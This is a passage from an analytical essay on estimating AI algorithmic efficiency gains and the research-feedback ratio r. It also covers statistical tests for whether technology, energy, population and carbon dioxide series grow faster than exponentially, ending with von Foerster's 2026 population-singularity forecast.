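Later researchers used broader measures of performance, and most found faster progress. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index to put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. To separate the effect of compute from that of better methods, they looked at three generations of Meta's Llama models. Models within a generation share a training recipe and differ mainly in size, so their score differences show how much compute alone adds. The researchers attributed the remaining improvement at the frontier to better methods.

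The compute needed for a fixed score fell about sixfold a year, averaged over the three generations. But the estimate was fourfold with Llama 2 and twentyfold with Llama 3.1, and the full range ran from no improvement to 50-fold. If compute adds less to the score, more of the progress must come from better methods, so a small change in the estimated effect of compute greatly changes the estimated effect of better methods.

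*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how fast the training compute needed to reach a given capability level is falling. It does this by drawing a line through the models that used the least compute at each level. The post was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. For models from 2023 to 2025, the compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line and 60-fold a year on a weighted average. The post forecasts a fall of about 20-fold for the coming year, with an 80% range of 2 to 200.

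Epoch AI reviewed these and other estimates in February 2026 and settled on a tenfold gain per year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times. It warned that benchmark scores may exaggerate the gains because developers train their models to do well on the tests.

### Which innovations mattered

A tenfold improvement each year would have made training a million times more efficient in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Epoch AI finds it hard to explain a gain that large by design changes alone, because the two models have fairly similar structures. To find out where the gains came from, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran ablation experiments for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, changing one component of a small Transformer at a time and measuring the compute needed to reach the same loss.

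Most changes saved less than half the compute. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from replacing the older LSTM with the Transformer, predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but the combined changes gave only 7.9-fold.

The researchers then trained both types of network at several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one, so the Transformer's advantage grows with the amount of compute. Extending the trend to the 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP typical of notable models in 2023 gives the following breakdown.

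| Change | Gain at 2023 compute |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early Transformer | 352-fold |
| Better balance between model size and training text | 3.7-fold |
| All other changes in the study | 2.6-fold |
| Total | about 3,360-fold |

The first two changes make up 88% of the total on a log scale, and both matter more at larger scales. Over the whole period from 2012, efficiency grew about 2.1-fold a year, compared with 2.8-fold in Epoch AI's 2024 study. The totals still differ by a factor of 6.5.

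If one method's advantage over another grows with compute, measured efficiency can rise without any new invention. For example, if the advantage is proportional to the cube root of compute, and compute grows 4.1-fold a year (the rate the researchers use for notable models), the advantage grows 1.6-fold a year. In the study, a series of modern Transformers gained about 63% a year in measured efficiency when compared with LSTMs. They showed no progress when compared with slightly simpler Transformers of the same size, because they were always twice as efficient as those models.

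Progress is slower at a fixed amount of compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates that efficiency at 10^18 FLOP doubled every 13 months, almost entirely because of the switch to the Transformer.

Epoch AI points out that the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the figures for 2023 extrapolate the measured trend by about five orders of magnitude. The researchers also didn't vary the training data, and Epoch AI thinks much of the recent progress came from data. One reason is distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT kept 97% of the performance of Google's language model BERT with 3% of the training compute. The 3% excludes the compute Google had used for BERT, so distillation looks like a large efficiency gain. Capabilities also improved in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training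 compute, and Epoch AI thinks better data explains this more easily than scale does.

### How the target changes the rate

Progress tends to look slower when measured against an easy target. According to *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), as compute grows, even early designs can soon reach an easy target, so better designs appear to add little. The scaling experiments also suggest that the Transformer has only a small advantage at the low level of compute an easy target requires. The effect isn't universal, since Hernandez and Brown found almost the same doubling time, 17 months, for a harder ImageNet target.

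Progress measured against a new, difficult target can look very fast because the first model to reach it is often inefficient. A company that wants to be first may use far more compute than necessary, and competitors can then match the result with much less. A reply to *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* on the forum LessWrong argued that a few such models, chiefly Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, drove MIRI's result, and that without them the rate would probably be close to earlier estimates. In an extreme case described by Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and had used about five times less training compute. A fivefold gain every month for a year would be a 244-million-fold improvement.

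The same problem appears in the price of using AI models, where there is much more data. Developers charge by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. Epoch AI tracked the lowest price at which customers could get a given score on each of six benchmarks. That price fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. The next table covers one of the benchmarks, GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The yearly rates for the 50% and 56% targets are calculated from Epoch AI's fitted prices.

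| Score to match | First model | Models in the fit | Period | Yearly fall in price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | GPT-4 | 6 | 21 months | 40-fold |
| 50% | GPT-4 Turbo | 6 | 13 months | 47-fold |
| 53% | GPT-4o | 4 | 7 months | about 900-fold |
| 56% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 | 8 months | about 250-fold |

Raising the target from 50% to 53% makes the fitted price fall about 19 times faster per year. Both fits end with the same model, Microsoft's Phi 4, at $0.12 per million tokens in December 2024. The 50% fit starts six months before the 53% fit, with GPT-4 Turbo at $15, and the lowest price only halved over those six months. The 53% fit starts just before the steepest fall.

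Epoch AI notes that the fastest price falls all came in the most recent year and may not last. Newer targets have shorter histories, which can consist almost entirely of the rapid fall after an expensive first entry. A plot of these rates of decline against the date each target was first reached would therefore slope upward, even if every target went through the same fast and slow phases.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that costs fell more slowly, by 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. They calculated the cost of running a whole benchmark. Newer models often cost less per token but use many more tokens because they reason at length before answering, so the price per token overstates the saving. They also included far more models in each fit and left out the early years of the market.

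Their rates also depended on the target. Among models grouped by GPQA Diamond score, the cost fell 31-fold a year in the highest group and 1.7-fold in the lowest. Cheaper chips and stronger competition also lower prices. The researchers therefore restricted the data to models that anyone can download and run, which leaves little room for profit margins, and removed the effect of cheaper hardware. They attributed about a threefold yearly fall to better algorithms.

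Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model rose 3- to 18-fold a year, while the cost of matching the previous year's performance fell sharply. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) tracked prices within fixed market segments instead of at fixed performance. Prices halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones, while flagship prices showed almost no exponential trend.

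*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three figures that imply similar halving times: 8 months from Epoch AI's estimate for training, 6 months from a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and 7½ months from the threefold yearly fall in the cost of running models. Efficiency in training and efficiency in use are different quantities, so the similar numbers don't confirm one another.

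Combining several targets can create an apparent acceleration even when efficiency grows at a constant rate on each one. Suppose efficiency grows twofold a year on one target and tenfold on another. The average of the two multipliers goes from 1 to 6, then 52, then 504, so its yearly growth rises from 6-fold to 8.7-fold to 9.7-fold. Averaging the logarithms instead gives constant growth of 4.5-fold a year. MIRI's post averaged the slopes on a log scale.

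### Effective compute

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If the first grows fivefold a year and the second threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. Hernandez and Brown multiplied OpenAI's estimate of a 300,000-fold growth in compute by a 25-fold gain in efficiency up to 2018 and got 7.5 million. Ho and colleagues multiplied a million-fold growth in compute by 22,000 and got 22 billion for 2014 to 2023.

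Any error in one factor carries over to the product. Epoch AI's current estimate for AlphaGo Zero implies 1,400-fold growth, and using that instead of OpenAI's figure would reduce the 7.5 million to 35,000.

Effective compute grows exponentially, like any product of two exponentials. With compute growing fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, it doubles about every 3.1 months, and this doubling time stays constant. If the efficiency gain depends on compute, as in the cube-root example, effective compute is proportional to compute to the power 4/3. It still grows exponentially if compute does, but both factors would slow down together if companies ran short of chips.

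Effective compute grows superexponentially only if the growth of at least one of its factors speeds up. Its growth can also appear to speed up when researchers start counting something new. Suppose that from 2024 onwards they include gains from post-training, the further training after the main run, and that these gains are threefold a year. The measured growth of effective compute would jump from 15-fold to 45-fold a year in 2024, which would be a single breakpoint between two exponentials.

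*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) describes effective compute as a relative measure, such as "four times GPT-4's effective compute" on a particular performance test. The same system would get a different number with a different test or reference model.

### Estimating r

Automated research could make the efficiency trend accelerate, because more efficient software can run more AI researchers on the same chips. Progress speeds up if r, here the ratio λ/β from the growth model, exceeds 1.

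λ and β can't be measured separately with the available data, but their ratio, r, can be estimated from two growth rates. When research input and efficiency both grow exponentially, r equals the log growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research input. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency in running models grows about 2.5-fold a year (0.92 on the natural-log scale) and that research staff at the leading companies grow about 2.4-fold (0.86), so r is 1.07, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52. On the central estimate, each doubling of cumulative research makes AI 2.1 times more efficient, which is only just enough to support the next doubling.

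Tadepalli sets this beside the other published estimates.

| Field and year of the estimate | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess, 2024 | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Several fields of AI, 2025 | none given | 1 to 4 |
| Computer vision, 2025 | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Computer vision, 2025, second study | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models, 2025 | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Efficiency in running AI models, 2026 | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

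Only the estimate for language models has a range entirely above 1. The other estimates are consistent with the feedback either speeding up or dying out.

r is proportional to the measured growth of efficiency, so it is just as sensitive to the choice of target. The next table gives r for several of the efficiency estimates, each divided by the same growth in research staff, 0.86. The estimates cover different periods, and some concern training while others concern the cost of running models, so the table shows only how much r depends on the estimate.

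| Efficiency estimate | Growth per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought, at a fixed 10^18 FLOP | 1.9-fold | 0.74 |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.1-fold | 0.86 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.8-fold | 1.2 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6-fold | 2.1 |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10-fold | 2.7 |
| MIRI's expectation | 20-fold | 3.5 |

In Tadepalli's simulations, the rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an intelligence explosion happens, more than all the other inputs combined. An explosion happens in 85% of the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency progress and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

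Research input, the other half of the ratio, is no more reliable. Staff numbers are a rough substitute for it, since they give little indication of how much of the work is research or how productive it is. A November 2025 article listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* warns that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and calls for experiments.

Research also needs compute for experiments, which has grown faster than staff. OpenAI's total computing power has grown about fourfold a year, or 1.39 on the log scale. If compute were the only input, Tadepalli's efficiency figure would give r = 0.66. If staff and compute counted equally, it would give 0.82. The right figure depends on how easily researchers could replace experiments with more thinking. There is little historical evidence on this because both inputs grew together.

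Training compute causes a similar problem, because some of the efficiency gain may come from running existing designs at larger scale, which takes no new research. Suppose efficiency grows threefold a year and 1.6-fold of that comes from scale alone. Research then accounts for only 1.9-fold, and r falls from 1.28 to 0.73. Epoch AI argues that existing models of an intelligence explosion leave this out and so overstate the effect of research. It also argues that many of them assume efficiency grows only threefold a year, which is too slow if the true figure is nearer tenfold. Using tenfold would roughly double r. On balance, Ho considers an explosion less likely than before writing the review, but doesn't think limited compute rules it out.

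Compute, staff and efficiency have all grown roughly exponentially, so their effects are hard to separate. The ratio of efficiency growth to staff growth, r, can be calculated whether or not one caused the other. If staff had grown half as fast and efficiency had grown at the same rate as it did, r would have come out twice as large. Showing that research effort drives efficiency would require cases where effort changed but compute did not.

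A past r above 1 may also not carry over to automated research. A July 2026 report on Epoch AI's list argues that even with millions of virtual researchers, how well they can divide up the work and combine the results may limit progress. The historical estimates come from human researchers, whose numbers grew about 2.4-fold a year, far more slowly than the number of AI researchers could grow.

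## Testing past data for growth faster than exponential

Each estimate of r uses one growth rate for efficiency and another for research input. If either rate has been rising, a single number doesn't show it. The usual check is to plot the logarithm of the quantity against the date and test whether the points follow a straight line or bend upwards.

Suppose someone measures a technology's performance, y, once a year and records log₂ y, so each increase of 1 is a doubling. The residual in the last column is the recorded log₂ y minus the value on the best-fitting straight line.

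| Year | log₂ y | Gain on the year before | Best straight line | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none | −0.33 | +0.33 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.07 | −0.07 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 2.47 | −0.27 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 1.4 | 3.87 | −0.27 |
| 4 | 5.2 | 1.6 | 5.27 | −0.07 |
| 5 | 7.0 | 1.8 | 6.67 | +0.33 |

The line rises by 1.4 doublings a year, but the yearly gains rose from 1.0 to 1.8 doublings, so the doubling time fell from 12 months to under 7. The line still has an R-squared (R²) of 0.99, meaning it accounts for 99% of the variation in the readings, so a high R² here doesn't show that growth was exponential. The readings lie exactly on the quadratic curve 0.9t + 0.1t². At year 10 the line gives 13.7 doublings and the quadratic gives 19, which is about a 40-fold difference in the quantity measured.

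### Why R-squared misses the bend

R² compares the line's errors with those of a flat line, which would mean no progress. A quantity that has doubled many times is so far from flat that R² is close to 1 for almost any rising line. If the technology in the example had gained one more doubling every year, the residuals would be the same, but R² would rise to 0.996.

World energy use shows the same problem in real data. In *Kardashev's Conundrum*, Gurovich (2026) fitted a straight line and an exponential growing 2.01% a year to the figures for 1965 to 2024. Both fits have an R² of 0.987, but the straight line would take about 1.6 × 10^15 years to reach the energy output of the Sun, while the exponential would take about 1,500. Gurovich considers neither extrapolation physically realistic.

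Even an R² of almost exactly 1 may not be enough, as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology shows with calibration data for a load cell, a device that measures force by how far it bends. How good the fit must be depends on its purpose. A model that explained just over half of the variation in stock prices would be very profitable.

The residuals are more informative. If the curve has the right shape, they scatter above and below zero without a pattern. In the example they are positive at both ends and negative in the middle, as they are when someone fits a straight line to data that curve upward. Other wrong shapes leave other patterns. In one of NIST's examples, the residuals from a quadratic fit to temperature data rise and fall in cycles, and their range is about fifty times that of the residuals from a more flexible curve.

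### Testing the quadratic term

A pattern in six residuals could be due to chance. To check, a researcher adds a term ct² to the straight line and tests whether c differs from zero by more than measurement error would explain. In the example, c is 0.1.

The likelihood-ratio test does this by comparing the likelihood of each curve, which is how probable the readings are under that curve. The test statistic is twice the increase in the logarithm of the likelihood when the researcher adds the extra term. If the errors follow a normal distribution with known standard deviation σ, the statistic equals the fall in the sum of squared residuals divided by σ², which here is 0.373/σ². With one extra parameter, the statistic exceeds 3.84 by chance alone only 5% of the time. The table shows the results of the test on the same six readings under different assumptions about their accuracy.

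| Typical error per reading | In doublings (σ) | Test statistic | Chance of a value this high if growth is exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 0.1 | 37.3 | one in a billion |
| 15% | 0.2 | 9.3 | 0.2% |
| 23% | 0.3 | 4.1 | 4% |
| 32% | 0.4 | 2.3 | 13% |
| 41% | 0.5 | 1.5 | 22% |

The same readings can therefore be overwhelming or weak evidence for acceleration, depending on how accurate they are. Many claims about technology trends include no error estimates for the individual points.

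Researchers who don't know the error have to estimate it from the scatter around the fitted curve. The textbook chapter *Testing for Lack of Fit* explains that the estimate is too large if the curve is too simple, because the scatter then includes the curve's misfit, and too small if the curve is so flexible that it follows the random errors. The straight line in the example implies an error of 0.31 doublings per reading, and someone who knows that the true error is 0.1 can conclude that the line has the wrong shape.

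With six readings and three fitted parameters, the estimate of the error is also very rough, so c has to be 3.2 standard errors from zero to count as significant, compared with about 2 when the error is known. If the true curve is the one in the example and each reading has an error of about 23%, the test would detect the bend only about 30% of the time. Failing to reject exponential growth in such a short series is therefore weak evidence that growth was exponential.

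Extending the series reduces the standard error of c far more than taking readings more often. Twelve yearly readings would cut it about sixfold, because a bend has more time to build up, while twelve readings spread over the original five years would cut it by only about a fifth.

NIST's *How can I test whether any significant terms are missing or misspecified* recommends such tests when residual plots leave doubt, but warns against using them instead of the plots.

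The test must also use the logarithm of the quantity. *Jolting Technologies* (2025), a paper on AI progress, instead tests for a positive third derivative of capability, meaning that its acceleration is increasing. Exponential growth has a positive third derivative at every date, so finding one doesn't show that growth is superexponential. The paper acknowledges that this condition isn't sufficient for shrinking doubling times, but it wrongly describes the condition as necessary. For example, 1 + t² has a third derivative of zero, but its doubling time shrinks between t = 0 and t = 1.

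### Six information-technology series

Nagy and colleagues ran the best-known test of this kind on technology data. They used a 2006 collection by Koh and Magee, who had estimated a constant growth rate for each series by fitting a straight line on a log scale. The data cover storage (from punch cards to optical disks), transmission (from single cables to optical cables) and calculation (from mechanical calculators to supercomputers). Koh and Magee measured performance and performance per dollar for each, which gives six series of record values.

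Koh and Magee's method assumes that the trend is straight on a log scale and that the errors are independent, are equally large at all dates, and follow a bell curve. Nagy and colleagues examined the residuals and found that the trend was not straight and the errors were not independent. They built a model that relaxes those two assumptions and keeps the other two.

To allow the trend to bend, they used a formula with an extra parameter, λ:

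y(t) = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ).

As λ approaches zero, this becomes e^(α + βt), an ordinary exponential. The exponential is therefore one member of a larger family, or "nested" in it, so the researchers can estimate λ from the data and check whether zero is a plausible value.

Differentiating the formula gives dy/dt = βy^(1−λ), which is the growth law dA/dt = kA^r with r = 1 − λ. Growth is therefore hyperbolic when λ is negative, because r is then above 1, and slower than exponential when λ is positive. At λ = 1 the quantity rises by the same amount each year.

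In this family the doubling time changes by 0.693 × λ years every year. If λ is −0.1, it shortens by about 25 days a year. Starting from 2 years, it would reach zero, the singularity, in 29 years. It would take 58 years if λ were −0.05 and 19 if λ were −0.15. A modest error in λ can therefore move the date by decades, which helps explain why Nagy and colleagues found their singularity dates too uncertain to use.

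They also let the errors be correlated. If a reading is above the trend, the next one probably is too, because the same unusually good machine or lucky period affects both. In their model, the correlation between errors d years apart is e^(−d/ρ), where ρ measures how long a disturbance lasts. If ρ is 3 years, the correlation is 0.72 for errors one year apart and 0.04 for errors ten years apart. They chose this form after comparing it with three others and fitted it separately to each series.

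Even with this allowance, λ was significantly below zero in all six series, so they rejected the exponential every time. This result is stronger than it would have been if they had assumed independent errors. The six results are not separate confirmations, though, because the performance and per-dollar series for calculation both follow the same succession of calculators and computers. The two series for storage and the two for transmission overlap in the same way.

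Nagy and colleagues also offered a reason why progress might follow this formula. They supposed that an innovation needs many separate pieces and arrives only when the last one is ready, so its date is the latest of many random dates. The latest of many independent dates usually follows one of three standard distributions. With a further assumption linking cost to the probability that an innovation has arrived by a given date, each distribution gives a different type of growth: slower than exponential, exponential or hyperbolic. In the hyperbolic case, there is a last possible date for any innovation, and that date is the singularity. But the argument is consistent with all three types, and the choice among them has to be made from data, so it adds no evidence for acceleration.

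### Comparing the curves that bend

Rejecting a single exponential doesn't show which curve should replace it. Nagy and colleagues compared a hyperbolic curve with doubly exponential and two-piece exponential curves. For the two-piece curve, they used a computer to find the breakpoint year that made the data most probable, rather than choosing it by eye.

The plain exponential is a special case of the two-piece curve, so a likelihood-ratio test can compare them. The two-piece curve has two extra parameters, the date of the break and the change in slope, and the usual 5% threshold for two parameters is 5.99. The two-piece curve passed this test for all six series.

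The likelihood-ratio test can't choose between the three bent curves, because none of them is a special case of another. For that, Nagy and colleagues used information criteria, which reward a high likelihood and charge for each parameter:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of parameters, n is the number of readings and L is the likelihood. A lower score is better. With eight or more readings, BIC has a larger penalty per parameter than AIC. The next table shows the penalties for a series of 20 readings. Each parameter count includes the two error parameters, σ and ρ.

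| Curve | Formula for ln y | Parameters | AIC charge | BIC charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | α + βt | 4 | 8 | 12.0 |
| Hyperbolic | (1/λ) ln(1 + λ(α + βt)) | 5 | 10 | 15.0 |
| Doubly exponential | ζ + e^(η + θt) | 5 | 10 | 15.0 |
| Two-piece exponential | α + βt, then slope β + γ after year τ | 6 | 12 | 18.0 |

A BIC difference of Δ corresponds roughly to odds of e^(Δ/2) in favour of the model with the lower score. A difference of 2 means odds of less than 3 to 1, while a difference of 10 means about 150 to 1.

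The two-piece exponential had a better BIC than the hyperbola in five of the six series, all except bandwidth. The hyperbola had a better BIC than the doubly exponential curve in four of the six. AIC gave similar results. Nagy and colleagues considered the differences much too small to rank the three curves, and they did not rule out that the doubly exponential curve would predict best, even though it came third. If two curves were equally good and the six series were independent, one or the other would have the better BIC in at least four series about 69% of the time.

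In *The singularity as a phase transition*, Nagy, Farmer and Gonzales (2011) drew a bolder conclusion from the same research. They argued that hyperbolic scenarios are "possible, plausible, and should be taken seriously", partly because the hyperbola had outperformed Kurzweil's double exponential more often than not. The statistics support this only weakly, because the data are compatible with a hyperbola but also with a curve that has no singularity.

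Nagy and colleagues disliked the two-piece exponential even though it scored best. A model that allows two growth rates gives no reason why there shouldn't be a third, so it is likely to predict badly. They also declined to treat the fitted breakpoints as technological revolutions. By contrast, the economist William Nordhaus, using his own measures of computer speed, concluded in 2007 that a major break occurred around the Second World War.

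The six tests reject a constant growth rate over a century or more. They don't show that the doubling time was still shrinking at the end of the data, because the two-piece curve has a constant doubling time after the breakpoint. A claim that a technology is accelerating today requires a test on recent data alone.

### One exponential after another

Many other researchers have found exponential growth in similar data. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) reports a consistent body of evidence that individual technologies improve at constant yearly rates over the long term. It cites, among other work, Koh and Magee's 2006 paper, the source of the six series in which Nagy and colleagues rejected the exponential. Like Nagy and colleagues, the 2020 paper uses only record-breaking results, so the choice of records doesn't explain the disagreement.

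One explanation is that the 2020 paper covers individual technologies, while the six series splice together several generations of technology that do the same job. If each generation improved exponentially and each successor improved faster than the last, the spliced series would grow faster than exponentially, even though no single technology had accelerated. *What Next?*, a 1999 list of research goals for computing, describes the price-performance of computers this way. Price-performance doubled every seven years from 1890 to 1960 and every 2.3 years with discrete electronics from 1955 to 1985, and a third curve followed.

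If this is right, future acceleration depends on whether another, faster technology arrives. Anyone who forecasts by extending a smooth curve through the whole history is assuming that one will arrive when the past pattern predicts.

Later data didn't clearly continue the bend. In 2014, Rieber and a co-author added prices for newer processors to Koh and Magee's series for computations per dollar and described the result as a continuing exponential. They judged this by eye on a log chart, a much weaker method than Nagy and colleagues used, and covered only a short additional period. Still, one would expect this kind of result if the acceleration came from a change of technology some decades earlier.

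### What goes wrong with few readings

Most series in technology forecasting are short, and several problems that hardly matter in long ones can then decide the result.

Correlated errors make a series look more informative than it is. For example, the price of hard drives per gigabyte had fallen exponentially for about 30 years when floods in Thailand destroyed several factories in October 2011. Prices rose, then stayed comparatively flat for the next few years. The floods pushed every reading in those years off the trend in the same direction, so an analyst who treated the readings as independent would count one event as several pieces of evidence for a change in the trend.

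In a long yearly series whose neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.72, the true uncertainty of a fitted slope or bend is about 2.5 times what the standard formula gives. A significance test that should wrongly reject a straight line 5% of the time would then do so about 40% of the time. Correcting for this is difficult in a short series, because the analyst has to estimate the correlation from the same few points, and a slow drift in the errors leaves the same pattern of residuals as a real bend.

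**Choosing a breakpoint after looking at the data** has a similar effect. Suppose an analyst could place the break in any of 20 years, and each placement had a 5% chance of looking significant by luck. If the 20 tests were independent, the chance that at least one looked significant would be 64%. Neighbouring years share most of their data, so the actual figure is lower, but it is still well above 5%. Someone who spots a bend on a chart, sets the break there and tests only the change in slope has searched all those years without correcting for the search.

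Nagy and colleagues counted the break date as an extra parameter, which roughly corrects for searching the data for that date. The correction can't be exact because, if growth is really exponential, there is no break and so no true date to estimate. It is safer to take the date from a source other than the data being tested.

In *Discovering a Regularity*, Kott, Perconti and Leslie (2019) compared five growth curves in a study of infantry weapons since about 1200. One curve has a break fixed at 1832. Another scholar had already argued that technological change sped up that year, but Kott and his colleagues chose it partly because it was close to the invention of the percussion cap and the Minié ball. The choice was therefore not entirely independent of the history of infantry weapons.

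Kott and colleagues studied more than 120 weapons, from longbows to assault rifles, over a period of 800 years. No single property of the weapons grew regularly, so they multiplied together muzzle velocity, range, projectile mass and rate of fire, each raised to a power, and chose the powers that made the combined measure best fit a growth curve. They found a superexponential trend, but part of its regularity comes from how they built the measure. Most claims begin with a measure and look for a curve that fits it. Kott and colleagues adjusted both at once, so a close fit is less surprising.

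**Unequal noise** matters because a test for curvature depends heavily on the points at either end, and the newest reading is often the least certain, as with recent AI models whose training compute outsiders have to infer. If the six readings at the start of this section had been exactly exponential, except that the last was one doubling too high, the fitted value of c would be 0.09, almost the same as the 0.1 produced by the real bend.

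When some measurements are less certain than others, the standard remedy is to give them less weight. Gurovich assumed errors of 5–10% for world energy data before 1980 and 1–2% after 2000. Weighting the data accordingly made the straight line about 5% steeper, but the line and the exponential remained indistinguishable. Nagy and colleagues assumed equal errors, so their fits give a nineteenth-century calculator the same weight as a modern supercomputer.

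**Low power** means that a test is likely to miss a real change. Climate scientists have faced this problem in disputing whether global warming has sped up. They test for a change in the slope of temperature, as a technology analyst does with the slope of a logarithm. Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues applied breakpoint models to four temperature records covering 1850 to 2023 in *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet* (2024). In most of the records, they found no change in the rate of warming after the 1970s. They also calculated how large a change would have to be for their method to detect it, which makes a negative result easier to interpret.

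Two years later, Grant Foster and Stefan Rahmstorf reported that warming had accelerated in the past decade. They first removed the estimated effects of volcanic eruptions, changes in the Sun and El Niño, a recurring warming of the Pacific, according to the American Geophysical Union's press release *In a first, researchers confirm global warming has accelerated in last decade* (2026). Removing these effects reduces noise, which makes a change of the same size easier to detect, but the result then depends on how well the researchers estimated them. Robert Lund, a statistician who worked on the 2024 study, was still unsure about the acceleration, according to Live Science's *The warming trend nearly doubled after 2014*.

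Analysts of technology rarely have a known source of variation that they can measure and subtract, as climate researchers can with El Niño. But they can report the smallest acceleration they could detect with their data, as Beaulieu and colleagues did.

### Population and carbon dioxide

Researchers have also made this comparison outside technology, with results that depend strongly on the period. Hüsler and Sornette (2011), in *Evidence for super-exponentially accelerating atmospheric carbon dioxide growth*, fitted an exponential and a hyperbolic curve to world population and to atmospheric carbon dioxide concentration. Both curves include a constant baseline, and only the part above it grows.

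| Data | Period | Better fit | Singularity date on the hyperbolic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 1850–1965 | hyperbolic | 1988 |
| Population | 1970–2008 | no difference | 3939 |
| Carbon dioxide | 1850–1954 | no difference | 2304 |
| Carbon dioxide | 1959–2009 | no difference | 2132 |
| Carbon dioxide | 1850–2009 | hyperbolic | 2129 |

The singularity dates for population show how unreliable such dates are. The hyperbolic curve clearly fit the data up to 1965 better than the exponential did, but it put the singularity in 1988, which has long passed. Von Foerster's fit to much the same history gave 2026. Moving the data window forward by a few decades then put the date almost two thousand years later.

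For 1970 to 2008, Hüsler and Sornette preferred the exponential because it is simpler, and concluded that population growth was settling into an exponential path. Their fitted curve doesn't really show this. The part above its baseline grows by only 0.067% a year, so the yearly increase rises by less than 3% over 38 years. The curve is almost a straight line on an ordinary chart. The population gains roughly the same number of people every year, so its percentage growth rate falls. The formula is called exponential, but its baseline let it fit growth that was slower than exponential.

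The baseline matters for carbon dioxide too, because the air contained plenty of it before industry began to add more. Suppose the natural level is 280 parts per million and the added amount starts at 10 and doubles every 30 years. The total goes from 290 to 300, 320, 360 and 440, rising by 3%, 7%, 12.5% and 22% in successive 30-year periods. A test on the logarithm of the total would find superexponential growth, although the added amount grows only exponentially. The same can happen with any technology measure that includes a fixed component, such as a system's total cost.

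Hüsler and Sornette based their evidence for accelerating carbon dioxide growth on two comparisons. In one, they fitted exponentials to an earlier and a later period, and the growth rate rose from 0.66% to 1.6% a year. Each fit had its own baseline, so the two rates don't measure growth in exactly the same quantity. The data sources also differed, with ice cores used for the earlier readings and air samples for the later ones.

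In the other comparison they joined the two periods, though they noted that the mixed sources didn't fully justify it. They called the hyperbolic curve the "clear winner", with squared errors 12% lower than those of the exponential. For one extra parameter, a reduction of that size would need about 30 independent readings to reach the 5% threshold in a likelihood-ratio test. The data cover 160 years, but the years aren't independent. Carbon dioxide accumulates in the air, so a year above the trend tends to be followed by another, and the number of effectively independent readings could be well below 30.

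They then repeated the hyperbolic fit on many shorter windows of the monthly record from Mauna Loa in Hawaii, with start dates from 1958 to 2006 and end dates from 1960 to 2009. The later windows gave stronger acceleration. But they had first smoothed the data over about ten years. Smoothing makes neighbouring values almost identical, so a window of a few years has dozens of monthly points but hardly more information than a single reading.

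Carbon dioxide may well have been accelerating, but these fits alone don't establish it. The tests of Nagy and colleagues allowed for correlated errors and penalised extra parameters, so their rejection of the exponential is better supported. But like Hüsler and Sornette, they measured how well each curve described the data used to fit it. Nagy and colleagues considered such fits unreliable guides to the future, and examined forecasting performance in follow-up work, including *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2012).

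## Testing a curve on data it was not fitted to

The best-known hyperbolic forecast came due on Friday, 13 November 2026. In November 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published a formula in the journal Science that put the world's population at infinity on that date. Their formula was

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where N is the number of people and t is the date in years. The exponent is so close to 1 that this is almost exactly the hyperbola C/(t_s − t). They reasoned that people who can communicate also cooperate, so a larger population copes better with nature and grows faster. They found the three constants by least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared errors, using 24 population estimates that went back to the time of Christ. The formula typically missed the estimates by about 7%.

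The fitted date had a margin of error of five and a half years either way. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says the exact day was a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday (quoted in Gibbs 2026, *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*).

The next table compares the formula with the actual population. Most of the actual figures come from Quaker Earthcare Witness (2021), and the 1997 figure comes from Discover's *End of the Population Explosion?* (1997). The last row uses the United Nations' estimate of the month when the population reached 8 billion.

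| Date | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1974 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 1997 | 6.3 | 5.8 |
| 2011 | 12.0 | 7.0 |
| November 2022 | 45 | 8.0 |

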